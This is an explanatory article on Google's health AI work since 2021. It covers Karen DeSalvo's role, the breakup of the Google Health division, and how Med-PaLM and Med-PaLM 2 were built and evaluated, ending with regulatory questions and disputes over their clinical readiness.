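# Google's health AI since 2021: Karen DeSalvo, Med-PaLM and patient data

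## How Google reorganised its health work in 2021, and what Karen DeSalvo did

Google Health is Google's name for its medical and health work. Since August 2021, no single department has run that work. Engineers in the search, cloud, research and wearables groups build the products, and an office of clinicians advises them. The physician Karen DeSalvo led that office from late 2019 to August 2025 and spoke publicly for Google on health. During those years, the company's researchers built Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2, two AI models that answer medical questions. DeSalvo's title of chief health officer makes her involvement in the models seem more obvious than it is.

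Both models are large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict text and can therefore produce it, including answers to questions. Developers can adapt such a model to medicine by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They test whether the adaptation worked with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions used to compare models' scores.

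### The division and its end

Google first used the name Google Health for a personal health record service that it opened in 2008 and closed four years later. MedCity News' *Google Health is history, but projects to continue* (2021) attributes its failure partly to a lack of users. In 2018 the company gave the name to a new division and recruited David Feinberg, then chief executive of the Pennsylvania health system Geisinger, to run it. Feinberg's job was to combine health projects that had developed separately across the company and turn them into businesses. The health team from DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, also joined the division.

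By mid-2021 Google Health had about 700 employees. On 17 June, according to a timeline in Becker's Hospital Review, Google began moving more than 130 of them to Search and to Fitbit, the fitness-band maker it had finished buying in January. That left about 570 people working mainly on regulation, health AI and tools for doctors. On 19 August Cerner, which sells electronic health record software, announced that Feinberg would be its next chief executive. The same day Jeff Dean, head of Google's research organisation and Feinberg's boss, told staff in a memo that Google Health would no longer function as a unit. The news site Insider reported on the memo on 20 August, and Google confirmed the dissolution.

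### Who reported to whom

Nearly all published accounts of the new reporting lines rely on Insider's report of that one memo, so agreement among half a dozen outlets is weaker evidence than it looks. Fierce Healthcare's *Google says health projects will continue* gives the usual version, in which DeSalvo would report to Kent Walker, the chief legal officer. The team building Care Studio, a patient-record search tool that hospitals were already piloting, would report to Dean. The health AI group, whose work included medical imaging, would report to Yossi Matias, the vice president for search and AI.

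Other outlets misreported this. Pennic (2021), in *Google Dissolves Health Division After VP Joins Cerner*, wrote that DeSalvo would report to Dean. Lovett, in *Google dismantles health division in strategy overhaul*, placed both DeSalvo and the record-search team under the chief legal officer, while the American Hospital Association's *Google Learns Again* placed that team under DeSalvo. The most likely cause is confusion between two similar names. DeSalvo ran a clinical team of health professionals who advise, while the record-search group was the "clinicians team" of engineers who write software for clinicians.

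Three weeks later, DeSalvo clarified part of the reorganisation in an interview for Bloomberg's *Google's medical chief says company shifting health focus*. She said the Care Studio engineers had moved to the research unit, which Dean led. Bloomberg also reported that DeSalvo's office was under the policy and legal arm. Both points match the usual account and are practically settled. Nobody disputed where the AI group went, though it seems Matias's organisation and the research division were not clearly separated. A Google spokesperson said that most health teams would be in research, and Matias was later listed on both Med-PaLM papers as a member of Google Research.

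Google responded to talk of a retreat by saying that it had cut no jobs, that the work would go on, and that "Google Health" would now cover health projects anywhere in the company. (Since May 2026 it has also been the name of a consumer product.) Dean said in a tweet that some teams would execute better if they sat closer to the products; *Google Health is being dismantled, but Big Tech's quixotic health ambitions persist* (Mukherjee, 2021) reproduces it. Fierce Healthcare reported that there would be no project changes at all, but the spokesperson cited in *Google Health is dead. (But this isn't the end of 'Google health.')* (Advisory Board, 2021) promised only that most projects and teams would stay as they were. The second version was safer, since on 27 August, eight days after the memo, Google went ahead with plans to shut down Streams, an app for hospital clinicians.

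### DeSalvo's career and remit

DeSalvo came to Google from public health. She trained at Tulane University's medical school in New Orleans, practised there as a primary care internist and rose to vice dean. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005 she led the creation of a network of neighbourhood clinics for poor and uninsured people, and from 2011 to 2014 she was the city's health commissioner, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Karen DeSalvo, Google's first chief health officer and former Obama healthcare official*. The Obama administration then made her national coordinator for health information technology, the official who sets federal policy on electronic records, and acting assistant secretary for health. In Fixing Healthcare's *FHC #42*, a podcast interview, she recalled that she first turned down the coordinator job because she did not think she had the background. Kathleen Sebelius, then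 the health secretary, persuaded her to take it.

Google hired DeSalvo in October 2019 from the University of Texas at Austin's Dell Medical School. Chief health officer was a new post, and Health Data Management's *Karen DeSalvo to join Google as chief health officer* placed it in Feinberg's division. DeSalvo said on the podcast that her assignment was to set up a clinical team that could work across the company, chiefly to improve the health information people find on Search, Maps and YouTube. The 2021 move therefore changed her post less than it changed the division around it. Her team already handled compliance, regulatory affairs and health equity, and it now did so company-wide. Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH21* (2021) reported that DeSalvo told a conference in October 2021 that the team guided Google on authoritative health information, regulated medical products, and the health and safety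 of employees.

DeSalvo is not an author of either Med-PaLM paper. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) has thirty authors, and *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) has thirty-one. Matias and Greg Corrado, another Google researcher, are authors of both. Both teams thank DeSalvo for "support", in the same sentence as Dean and other senior figures. They thank Michael Howell, her deputy, for insights and feedback, which suggests that he was more closely involved in the work.

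As Google's chief health officer, DeSalvo ran an office that could advise researchers on clinical questions and help steer medical products through regulation. It also helped decide what counted as trustworthy health information. In an interview for Digital Health News, *Google Health's Karen DeSalvo says trust is 'job one'* (2023), she described several checks on a health product: Google's AI principles, which she called a filter, a review by the company's equity team, and the ordinary regulatory process for medical-grade AI. Med-PaLM had gone only to a few US partners, including the Mayo Clinic, that accepted those principles and agreed to test it responsibly.

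People who reported to Dean or Matias chose the training data, designed the tests and set the publication date, and DeSalvo had no line authority over them. It is less clear whether she could have stopped a release, but she did not claim a veto in any of these interviews. If her side of the company had one on legal or regulatory grounds, it more plausibly lay with Walker.

Profiles of DeSalvo tend to be more generous. Park, in *Karen DeSalvo*, an entry in *Time* magazine's 2025 list of influential people in health, credited Google Health under her leadership with the latest version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but it came from Google DeepMind. Aguilar (2025), in *Google's Dr. Karen says farewell*, a newsletter for the medical news site STAT, wrote that it was "unclear" how much credit she could take for Google's health AI, and the author lists and reporting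 lines support that answer.

### What DeSalvo argued for

DeSalvo argued most consistently that Google should build health into products people already use. "We are not retrenching on health," she told Bloomberg in September 2021, arguing that a separate unit could not reach people at the moment they needed help. She said the company had learned this from the pandemic. In Axios' *Google exec lays out dispersed health strategy*, she later said that half a billion people ask Google's search engine a health question every day. That reach would appeal to a former city health commissioner, since no clinic or public agency has contact with so many people.

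With that kind of reach, the main problem is the quality of the information, and Google turned to outside bodies for help with it. By 2023 it had a framework for identifying credible sources, drawn up with input from the US National Academy of Medicine and the World Health Organization, and had just begun to let licensed healthcare providers in the UK apply for that recognition. On the Fixing Healthcare podcast during the Covid-19 pandemic, DeSalvo described the company's role as "amplification of information, not creation of the content", especially on Search. That description is defensible for a search engine but much harder to defend for a language model, which writes the answer itself and may have no single source to label. By June 2023 she was telling Digital Health News that language models could widen access to help for the billions of people without health care, a more ambitious goal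 than amplifying existing information.

Her view of doctors' role changed less. DeSalvo said on the podcast that AI reads images well and does not tire, but she wanted both an AI and a human to examine a prostate tissue slide: "not supplantation, but significant augmentation". In 2023 she compared a language model to an excellent medical student who gathers the patient's history and medicines before the appointment, so that the doctor can look at the patient instead of the screen. A student's work also has to be checked, and in 2024 she acknowledged that this was true of AI. Google researchers had just reported that their model could write reports on three-dimensional CT scans, and that 53 per cent of the reports were clinically acceptable. DeSalvo told Axios that most such uses still needed "a lot of human oversight". She wanted the models' quality and safety to be assessed much as the profession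 assesses physicians.

The most considered statement published under DeSalvo's name is a short article in the medical journal *JAMA*. *Three Epochs of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Howell, Corrado and DeSalvo, 2024) addresses hospital leaders deciding where and when to use AI. AI 1.0 covers programs that follow rules written by people, together with probabilistic models. AI 2.0 began with deep learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples. AI 3.0 is generative AI, where a plain instruction changes what the model does. For example, a model asked to write a note for a specialist will produce a very different text if asked to write it for the patient's mother. Howell and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme loses nuance, but their practical point is that each epoch has different capabilities and risks. A hospital's good record with image-reading software therefore does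 not show that it knows how to supervise a chatbot.

### For and against a dispersed structure

Within days of the breakup, Jordan Angers, an analyst at the healthcare research firm Advisory Board, argued in favour of it. Angers said the division's products had little in common and served different users, so managers could now work on the products instead of on fitting them together. Jeff Becker, of the market research firm CB Insights, partly agreed. He told Fierce Healthcare that it might be more pragmatic to let each business pursue health in its own way, since several were already doing well, but he also considered Google's health strategy "notoriously fractured". Google Health, Google Cloud and Verily, Alphabet's life sciences company, each had its own plan for selling to health organisations, and Bloomberg noted that the overlap with Alphabet's other health companies had confused partners.

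Becker's complaint was about strategy, but Care Studio illustrates a separate worry about accountability. Google had developed the tool with the hospital network Ascension through Project Nightingale, which gave Google access to protected health information, meaning identifiable patient data covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law. When press criticism led to a federal inquiry, Feinberg, who ran the division responsible, had to give assurances about the data. After August 2021, the tool's engineers reported to Dean and the compliance staff reported to Walker. The executive whom the public associated with Google's health work managed neither the Care Studio engineers nor the health AI engineers.

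Two things weaken this objection. The old division never held all the health work, since Cloud and Verily had run their own health businesses throughout. It can also be useful for compliance staff not to report to the person trying to ship the product. Nor can we conclude from a reporting chart alone that a fault went uncorrected because nobody was responsible for it. Still, the new arrangement made it harder to credit anyone for success or blame anyone for failure. DeSalvo told the 2021 conference that her team's purpose was to help billions of people be healthier, not to make money from particular products. It is harder to tell whether Google has missed that goal than whether a wearable has sold poorly.

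### Retirement and succession

DeSalvo announced her retirement on LinkedIn on 2 May 2025. Her last day was 1 August, a Google spokesperson told Healthcare Dive, and Howell took over. Howell had been chief clinical officer and DeSalvo's deputy since 2020, and was previously chief quality officer at University of Chicago Medicine. Google decided not to refill the post of chief clinical officer but kept the clinical team that works across its products.

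In March 2025, shortly before the announcement, DeSalvo compared AI's likely effect on medicine with that of penicillin, adding the condition "if we are strategic" (Fletcher, 2025, *Google building trust in AI, says health chief*). In *Is AI Public Health's New Ally?* (Williams, 2025), a podcast released that September, she argued that government should both regulate health AI and bring the parties together, and warned that humanoid robots will raise ethical problems of their own. The podcast was probably recorded before she left, because its guest biography describes her as leading a team at Google. She has since appeared as Google's former chief health officer on *The New Care Dyad*, an episode of the podcast The Heart of Healthcare. *The New Care Dyad* covers patients who consult a search engine or an AI model long before they see a doctor, and the friction to expect as US states experiment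 with AI in medical decisions. She also sits on the boards of Welltower and Cityblock Health.

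## How Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2 were built and tested

Google's researchers posted the Med-PaLM preprint in December 2022 and the Med-PaLM 2 preprint in May 2023. The journal versions appeared in July 2023 and January 2025, and by the later date newer general-purpose models had changed the field. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a 2025 literature survey, calls the series a landmark and credits the first model with setting baselines and methods of evaluation. The tests of free-text answers are more useful than the better-known exam scores, because a patient who asks a question gets prose back.

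### Passing the exam

The researchers first assembled a benchmark, MultiMedQA, from seven sets of English-language questions. Four sets are multiple choice. MedQA has 1,273 test questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams. PubMedQA pairs each question with the abstract of a research paper, and the answer is yes, no or maybe. The fourth set is the clinical parts of a general test called MMLU, which cover subjects such as anatomy and genetics.

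The other three sets call for long-form answers, which have no answer key, so people have to judge them. LiveQA contains questions the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine, and MedicationQA contains questions about drugs. Google made HealthSearchQA itself by collecting the questions a search engine suggested for a list of conditions and symptoms. The final version has 3,173 questions, including "Is blood in phlegm serious?"

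Med-PaLM was built from PaLM, a general Google model with 540 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. PaLM was trained on web pages, books, news, computer code and social media conversations. In the preprint, Singhal and colleagues gave PaLM five sample questions with answers and tested it on the four-option version of MedQA, where it scored 58.9 per cent. A version with 8 billion parameters scored 25.7 per cent, about what guessing would give. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on many kinds of task phrased as instructions, scored 60.3 per cent.

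Asking Flan-PaLM to reason step by step before answering made no difference to that score. But the score rose to 67.6 per cent when the researchers sampled 11 chains of reasoning for each question, with some randomness so that they differed, and took the most common answer. The previous best was 50.3 per cent, from a much smaller model trained only on biomedical papers and abstracts. On PubMedQA, however, taking the most common answer lowered Flan-PaLM's accuracy from 79.0 to 75.2 per cent.

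The researchers also used agreement among sampled answers as a crude measure of confidence. They took 41 samples per question, and when they withheld the 45 per cent of answers with the least agreement, accuracy on the rest rose to 82.5 per cent. This somewhat qualifies the computer scientist Tony Cohn's comment to the Science Media Centre that language models, unlike doctors, cannot yet detect their own uncertainty. His other point, that benchmark questions can only sample the limits of a model's knowledge, still holds.

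Flan-PaLM achieved the 67.6 per cent score that is often credited to Med-PaLM, including on Google Research's project web page, *Med-PaLM*. Med-PaLM scored 67.2 per cent, according to the preprint on Med-PaLM 2 by Singhal and colleagues. The difference hardly matters, since both scores are above the 60 per cent that Google treats as a pass, but the attribution does, because it means a general model had passed before anyone tuned it for medicine.

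### Tuning with 65 examples

Medical exam questions are tidy cases written by experts, with a list of options and one preferred answer. In practice, doctors must first get the facts from the patient, many medical decisions have no single preferred answer, and members of the public ask questions without listing options. Flan-PaLM picked the right exam option about two times in three but could still explain medicine badly. When clinicians read its free-text answers to consumer questions, they found that only 61.9 per cent agreed with scientific consensus.

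The researchers used instruction prompt tuning, which avoided the expense of retraining all 540 billion parameters or paying clinicians to write thousands of examples. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers before processing it, and in PaLM that list is 18,432 numbers long. Instruction prompt tuning places 100 extra lists, which don't correspond to actual words, in front of the prompt.

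The extra lists started as random numbers. For each training example, the researchers showed the model the question and adjusted only these numbers to make the clinician's answer more probable, leaving the model itself frozen. They trained 100 × 18,432, or about 1.84 million, numbers, roughly one for every 300,000 in the model. In use, the learned prefix comes first, then an ordinary written prompt with instructions and sample answers, then the question.

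Five clinicians in the US and UK wrote the example answers. They discarded any question if they felt they couldn't write an ideal answer, for instance because the necessary information was unknown. That left 65 examples according to the *Nature* paper by Singhal and colleagues, or 40 according to the preprint. The filtering makes sense for quality, but it probably left Med-PaLM with few examples of how to handle questions that medicine cannot answer.

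### Med-PaLM against clinicians

The human test used 140 consumer questions that were not among the training examples. One group of clinicians wrote answers. Nine other clinicians, based in the US, UK and India, rated those answers and the ones from Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM without knowing the source of each. Each answer was rated by one clinician. Five people in India without medical training separately judged whether the answers were helpful. The table gives the *Nature* figures.

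| Share of answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Omit important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Contain inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Contain biased information | 7.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Helpful, according to lay raters | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

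(The preprint's introduction put possible harm at 5.8 per cent for Med-PaLM and 6.5 per cent for clinicians, so older accounts may differ slightly.)

Med-PaLM improved greatly on Flan-PaLM in consensus, harm and omissions, which is remarkable for 65 examples. Its near-tie with clinicians deserves more caution. The gap on harm is smaller than one answer in 140, and raters had to estimate what might happen if someone acted on an answer. They used a severity scale designed for incidents in healthcare, and Singhal and colleagues warned that it might not be valid for this purpose. The low bias figures are even weaker evidence, because most of the questions mentioned no particular group of patients.

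Med-PaLM clearly fell short on incorrect content. Raters found it in 18.7 per cent of the model's answers, or about 26, compared with 2 of the clinicians' answers. The increase from Flan-PaLM's 16.1 per cent is only about four answers and could easily be due to chance, but the gap with the clinicians could not. The raters evidently did not consider most of these errors dangerous, since they rated far fewer answers as harmful.

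The paper concluded that Med-PaLM "remains inferior to clinicians". It called for future models to base answers on authoritative sources, convey uncertainty and work in languages other than English. It also noted that a model trained at one point in time may repeat a medical consensus that has since been abandoned, although this was not often observed with Med-PaLM.

### Building Med-PaLM 2

Google announced Med-PaLM 2 in March 2023, less than three months after the Med-PaLM preprint. It used a newer base model, PaLM 2, which the researchers fine-tuned instead of training a prefix as they had for Med-PaLM. They fine-tuned it on the training portions of five MultiMedQA datasets: 182,822 questions from MedMCQA, 10,178 from MedQA, and a total of 64 examples from the three consumer datasets.

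If weighted by number alone, those 64 examples would have been a tiny share of the training mix compared with the exam questions. The researchers therefore raised their share to a quarter, giving each example about 1,900 times the weight of a single MedMCQA question. Med-PaLM 2's way of answering patients, like Med-PaLM's, was thus based on a few dozen examples.

For multiple-choice tests, the researchers replaced the simple vote with a method they called ensemble refinement. The model first writes 11 draft answers to a question, each with its reasoning. It then receives the question and all 11 drafts and writes an improved explanation and answer. It does this second step 33 times, and the most common result is the final answer. Unlike a plain vote, this method lets a well-reasoned minority draft influence the result. On MedQA, the general version of Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7 per cent with five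 examples in the prompt, 83.7 per cent with reasoning and a vote, and 85.4 per cent with ensemble refinement.

Most of the gain therefore came before refinement. The full procedure generates 44 texts per question, and because this takes so much computation, the researchers used it only for multiple-choice questions. They did not use it for the long-form answers that physicians later praised.

Google publicised a higher score, 86.5 per cent, from a variant fine-tuned only on MedQA. A different model answered the consumer questions. Google Research described the result as the first to reach "human expert level", though the published tables compared it with other models, not with doctors. The closest was GPT-4-base, an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored 86.1 per cent, a difference of about five answers on the 1,273 questions.

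The prompting was also unequal. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4-base scored 86.1 per cent, the public GPT-4 81.4 per cent and Med-PaLM 2's general version 79.7 per cent. I would therefore not read the MedQA results as evidence that medical fine-tuning beat a strong general model, though the Google team could not check how many test questions were in GPT-4's training data.

Singhal and colleagues searched PaLM 2's training text for each test question, counting an overlap if the whole question or a stretch of at least 512 characters appeared there. Only 12 MedQA questions overlapped, so memorisation probably explains little of Med-PaLM 2's score on that test. The overlap was larger in other sets, up to 48 per cent in medical genetics, but the model did significantly better on overlapping questions only in MedMCQA, by 4.6 percentage points. With a looser 120-character match, they again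 reported one significant difference, but their table shows two. The other is a ten-point advantage in professional medicine.

### Physicians' preferences

When the researchers repeated the original 140-question test, it was too small to separate answers of similar quality, even though physicians now rated each new answer three times. Answers from Med-PaLM 2, Med-PaLM and physicians all scored around 92 per cent on agreement with consensus. In *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025) reported no significant differences on any point after correcting for the number of comparisons.

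The researchers turned to pairwise ranking, in which a physician sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one on a given criterion, or declares a tie. They used 1,066 consumer questions and a pool of 15 physician raters, who did not know the source of either answer. The raters preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those written by physicians on eight of nine criteria. They judged that Med-PaLM 2's answer better reflected medical consensus in 72.9 per cent of comparisons, against 11.8 per cent for the physician's. They judged the physician's answer more likely to cause harm in 44.5 per cent of comparisons, and Med-PaLM 2's in 6.7 per cent.

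The exception was that Med-PaLM 2's answers contained more inaccurate or irrelevant content. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a later summary, lists accuracy among the points on which physicians preferred the model, even though the model did worse on the point closest to accuracy in the ordinary sense.

The eight points overlap, since an answer that includes more facts is likely to do well on knowledge recall, completeness and reasoning all at once. The comparison also depended on what the physicians thought they had to write, and many seem to have concluded that a short answer was enough. They could consult references and take as long as they liked, but their instructions were to write for a layperson of average reading ability, with no clinical setting and no examples of what raters would prefer.

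### The price of longer answers

On the 140-question set, physicians' answers were much shorter than Med-PaLM 2's, with a median length of 337.5 characters compared with 794. The longest answer from a physician was 615 characters, so more than half of Med-PaLM 2's answers were longer than any physician's.

The pairwise results give a rough estimate of the trade-off in Med-PaLM 2's longer answers. In 1,000 comparisons, the physician's answer would omit more of the important information 640 times and the model's 63 times, a net advantage of 577 for the model. The model's answer would contain more inaccurate or irrelevant content 266 times and the physician's 141 times, a net disadvantage of 125. The remaining comparisons are ties. On these figures, the model is preferable unless an error is more than about 4.6 times as bad as an omission (577 divided by 125).

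That calculation is crude because the raters counted unnecessary and false content together, although the two are not equally serious. They would have put a wrong dose in the same category as an unneeded sentence about hydration.

When physicians rated answers one at a time, they found important content missing from 11.9 per cent of Med-PaLM 2's answers and 12.9 per cent of physicians' answers. The large gap in omissions appeared only when raters saw a long answer beside a short one. The comparison may have revealed omissions that raters had missed, but it may also have made adequate short answers look incomplete. In the preprint, Singhal and colleagues called the improvement on missing content significant, even though their table gave a p-value of 0.78 against physicians and 0.43 against Med-PaLM. The claim does not appear in the journal version.

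Length alone does not explain the errors. When answers were rated individually, 10.0 per cent of Med-PaLM 2's contained inaccurate or irrelevant information, compared with 2.9 per cent of physicians' and 18.6 per cent of Med-PaLM's. Med-PaLM had the highest rate even though its answers, with a median length of 565.5 characters, were shorter than Med-PaLM 2's.

Singhal and colleagues acknowledged that the length of its answers may have helped Med-PaLM 2 in the ratings. They added that the right length depends on the patient. If someone asks whether a symptom is worrying, it may be better to ask about their medical history than to list every possible cause. Their tests could not measure this, because each consisted of one question and one answer.

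### Adversarial and bedside questions

Ordinary consumer questions are fairly easy to answer safely, so the researchers also wrote 240 adversarial questions meant to draw out harmful or biased answers. Of these, 182 concerned health equity issues, such as access to insurance or the quality of hospital care. The rest covered subjects including drug use, suicide and medical misinformation. Four physicians rated each answer. They judged the likelihood of harm to be low in 90.6 per cent of ratings for Med-PaLM 2, compared with 79.4 per cent for Med-PaLM.

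One question was why Black women in the US die of breast cancer more often than white women, despite developing it less often. Med-PaLM's answer included late diagnosis and aggressive tumours. Med-PaLM 2's answer added barriers to good health care, and the rater preferred it on consensus, reasoning and completeness.

Even so, raters judged Med-PaLM 2's answers to be in line with consensus only 76.9 per cent of the time, well below its result on ordinary questions. The researchers did not collect physicians' answers to the adversarial set, so it is unknown how well physicians would have done. They cautioned against treating the set as a comprehensive test of safety or bias.

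The journal version added a small test much closer to medical practice. From 2017 to 2018, a Stanford Medicine consultation service analysed anonymised patient records to answer questions that came up while specialists were treating patients. Clinicians without access to Med-PaLM 2 removed the questions that depended on information only Stanford had, then chose 20 of the rest for the test.

For these questions Med-PaLM 2 could search the web, through a procedure called chain of retrieval:

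1. The model writes an initial answer.
2. It splits that answer into separate claims.
3. It writes search queries to check the claims.
4. Google Search retrieves relevant studies and websites.
5. The model summarises each document.
6. It writes a final answer from the question and the summaries.

The researchers left the initial answer out of the last step because, when they included it, the model tended to stick to it regardless of what the documents contained.

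Specialists in the relevant field and generalist physicians also answered each question, again with references and no time limit. Eleven generalists and one specialist then ranked the three answers by usefulness. Specialists preferred Med-PaLM 2's answer to the generalist's 65 per cent of the time, while generalists rated the two about equally. Both groups preferred the specialist's answer to the model's about 60 per cent of the time.

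With one specialist rating per question, 65 per cent means 13 questions out of 20. Chance alone would produce a result at least that high about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that the model beat generalists. The harm ratings were also too close to distinguish the three sources. Specialist raters considered 17 of the model's answers harmless, compared with 19 of the generalists' and 18 of the specialists'. Singhal and colleagues called the study a pilot and suggested that such a model might help staff who have little access to specialists, if trials in real workflows confirmed this.

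Alphabet funded both studies and employed most of the authors. Google kept the code and weights of both models private, so independent researchers could not run the models themselves to check the results. The *Nature* paper cited the risk of unmonitored medical use as the reason, and the second paper added intellectual property and "commercial viability considerations". By January 2025, Google had used Med-PaLM 2 as a basis for MedLM, a set of commercial models for its cloud customers.

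## Med-PaLM 2 in hospitals and the dispute over clinical readiness

Google began letting a few customers test Med-PaLM 2 in April 2023, a month before its researchers posted their results. The Mayo Clinic was one of them, according to *Warner Urges Google to Protect Patients and Ensure Ethical Deployment* (2023), a press release from Sen. Mark Warner's office. Google said the model could answer medical questions, summarise documents and organise health data. Outsiders knew little about which hospitals were testing it.

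The Wall Street Journal reported on the tests on 8 July. It quoted a senior research director at Google who did not yet want this kind of technology "in my family's healthcare journey". This is only one person's opinion, but the director had worked on the model and had a commercial reason to praise it.

### Warner's twelve questions

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, repeated the remark in a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 8 August. Warner (2023) had a local reason to write, since VHC Health in Arlington belongs to the Mayo Clinic's care network. He had already criticised Google in 2019 over Project Nightingale. He now feared that competition for market share would bring "unproven technology" into hospitals too early, causing diagnostic errors and widening racial disparities.

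Warner also pointed out that Med-PaLM 2's answers contained more inaccurate or irrelevant content than physicians' answers. This was the only criterion on which the physicians did better, and he left out the eight on which the model did better.

Google responded the same day. In a short statement quoted in The Hill's *Senator warns Google over AI use in hospitals*, a spokesperson said that a select group of organisations was doing limited testing and that "these customers retain control over their data". The statement addressed only a small part of the letter. Google covered more of it in the documents for MedLM, the commercial version it released four months later. The table compares Warner's questions with two of these documents: Google Cloud's model card, *MedLM*, which describes the models' uses, data and limits, and its *MedLM models overview*.

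| Subject | What Warner asked | What Google stated in the MedLM documents |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Had Google tested whether the model tells users what they want to hear? | Nothing |
| Memorised data | How had Google checked for leaks of sensitive training data? | No test described, but the licensed medical data was de-identified |
| Training data (two questions) | Did it include protected health information? Did Google retrain models on hospitals' data? | Web text, public datasets and de-identified private data; never customers' data |
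| Prompts | Did Google keep what hospitals typed in, and why? | Customers control their data; no list of purposes |
| Documents | What test results and other information did hospitals receive? | A model card, but no account of what the 2023 testers received |
| Updating | How often did Google retrain the model, and did hospitals get the latest version? | Google will keep refreshing the models; no schedule |
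| Extent | Which hospitals had the model? | No list |
| Patients (two questions) | Did patients know about the AI, and could they opt out? | Nothing on notice or opt-out |
| Over-reliance (two questions) | What licence terms and other guardrails prevented misuse? | No clinical use; a person must review every draft |

The silence on flattery is a real gap, because a doctor who asks a model to confirm a wrong diagnosis needs it to disagree. Warner had asked whether Google made sure that hospitals notified patients. Google could reasonably reply that hospitals deal with patients and a software supplier does not, but it could have required this in a licence.

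### What hospitals could do with MedLM

Google released MedLM on 13 December 2023 in two sizes. In a pilot at the US hospital chain HCA Healthcare, the technology supported Augmedix software that turns doctors' conversations with patients into medical notes. These notes can contain dangerous mistakes, but the doctor who was in the room has a good chance of catching them. Other early customers used MedLM for work less directly tied to patient care, according to The Decoder's *Google releases MedLM models for healthcare AI applications*. BenchSci used it to look for links between diseases and biomarkers, and the consultancies Accenture and Deloitte tested it on clinical documents.

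Google's terms restricted MedLM to this sort of work and barred customers from using it for diagnosis, treatment or direct patient care. A hospital could use it to draft a visit summary, but not to suggest follow-up options based on a patient's latest mammogram report or to monitor records for signs of sepsis. Professionals could ask it medical questions only for education. Google Cloud also warned that the model lacked grounding in authoritative sources and a way to account for changes in medical consensus, both of which the first Med-PaLM paper had called for.

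In the model card, Google nevertheless repeated its claim that Med-PaLM 2 had reached "human expert level" on exam questions. Software that diagnoses patients can count as a medical device and need a regulator's clearance. Without clearance, Google would have had to exclude diagnosis however good the model was, so the ban alone does not show that Google considered its claim hype.

Google Cloud prohibited patients from using MedLM directly, which limits what "expert" can mean here. New doctors pass the same kind of exam and then work under supervision for years. The Decoder's coverage of the launch nevertheless listed patient-facing chatbots among the uses MedLM was designed for.

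MedLM lasted less than two years. When a developer asked on a Google Cloud forum how to connect to the models, in the thread *Using MedLM with google-genai lib*, the reply was that Google had deprecated them and that access would end on 29 September 2025. The reply didn't include a reason, but the models had probably become obsolete. Even at MedLM's launch, The Decoder noted that Microsoft had shown that GPT-4, a general model, outperformed Med-PaLM 2 with the right prompt.

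Microsoft's result with a prompting method called Medprompt raised the question of whether a strong model needed medical tuning. Google's researchers later skipped this tuning in some of their work. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists assessed real patients' records with or without AI help. The AI was an ordinary Gemini model with no medical fine-tuning, which searched the web and criticised its own drafts.

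### The case against readiness

Critics can argue against using Med-PaLM 2 in patient care without proving it was dangerous, because Google's tests could not show it was safe or useful there. Their most common objection is that exam scores do not measure the quality of care. Google's defenders can reply that a bad score would at least have ruled the model out, and that Google also had physicians rate its free-text answers.

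Exam questions tend to resemble textbook cases, and later tests of other chatbots suggest how much such questions can miss. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai wrote 60 patient scenarios for ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. In 52 per cent of the clear emergencies, the service recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. According to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, it did well on textbook cases such as stroke. But it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours.

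Patients also bring false beliefs to a consultation. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) added misinformation to medical questions and gave them to models that patients are likely to use. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 of these tasks. In 34 of them (38 per cent), the model accepted the misinformation, chose a wrong answer and gave a response that could cause serious harm. The false claims were planted, so this figure does not measure how often such failures happen in practice. It does suggest that Warner was right to ask about flattery, because the danger in both cases is a model that agrees with what it is told.

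For Med-PaLM 2, Google had more than one physician rate each answer, instead of just one as before, but even a perfect result on 140 answers would be weak evidence that the model doesn't make rare, disastrous errors.

Even if raters had found no severely harmful answers among the 140, the true rate could still have been roughly one in 50. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)¹⁴⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 ÷ 140, or 2.1 per cent. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, Google would have needed about 3,000 answers with no severe harm, and raters who never missed one.

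Extra raters also help when people disagree about what counts as harm. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark, draws on 12,747 judgements from an expert panel. The experts considered both harmful advice and harmful omissions, and the researchers classed an AI recommendation as severely harmful only if all the experts agreed. This stops one overcautious expert from inflating the count, but it may understate the harm.

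The published ratings also cannot settle how far length swayed physicians towards Med-PaLM 2, because the raters saw every answer at its original length.

The most serious objection is that nobody had tested Med-PaLM 2 in a conversation or followed a patient afterwards. Research normally begins with simpler tests, but that would not justify relying on the model in a clinic. Google began to fill this gap in testing with a different system.

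### AMIE and real patients

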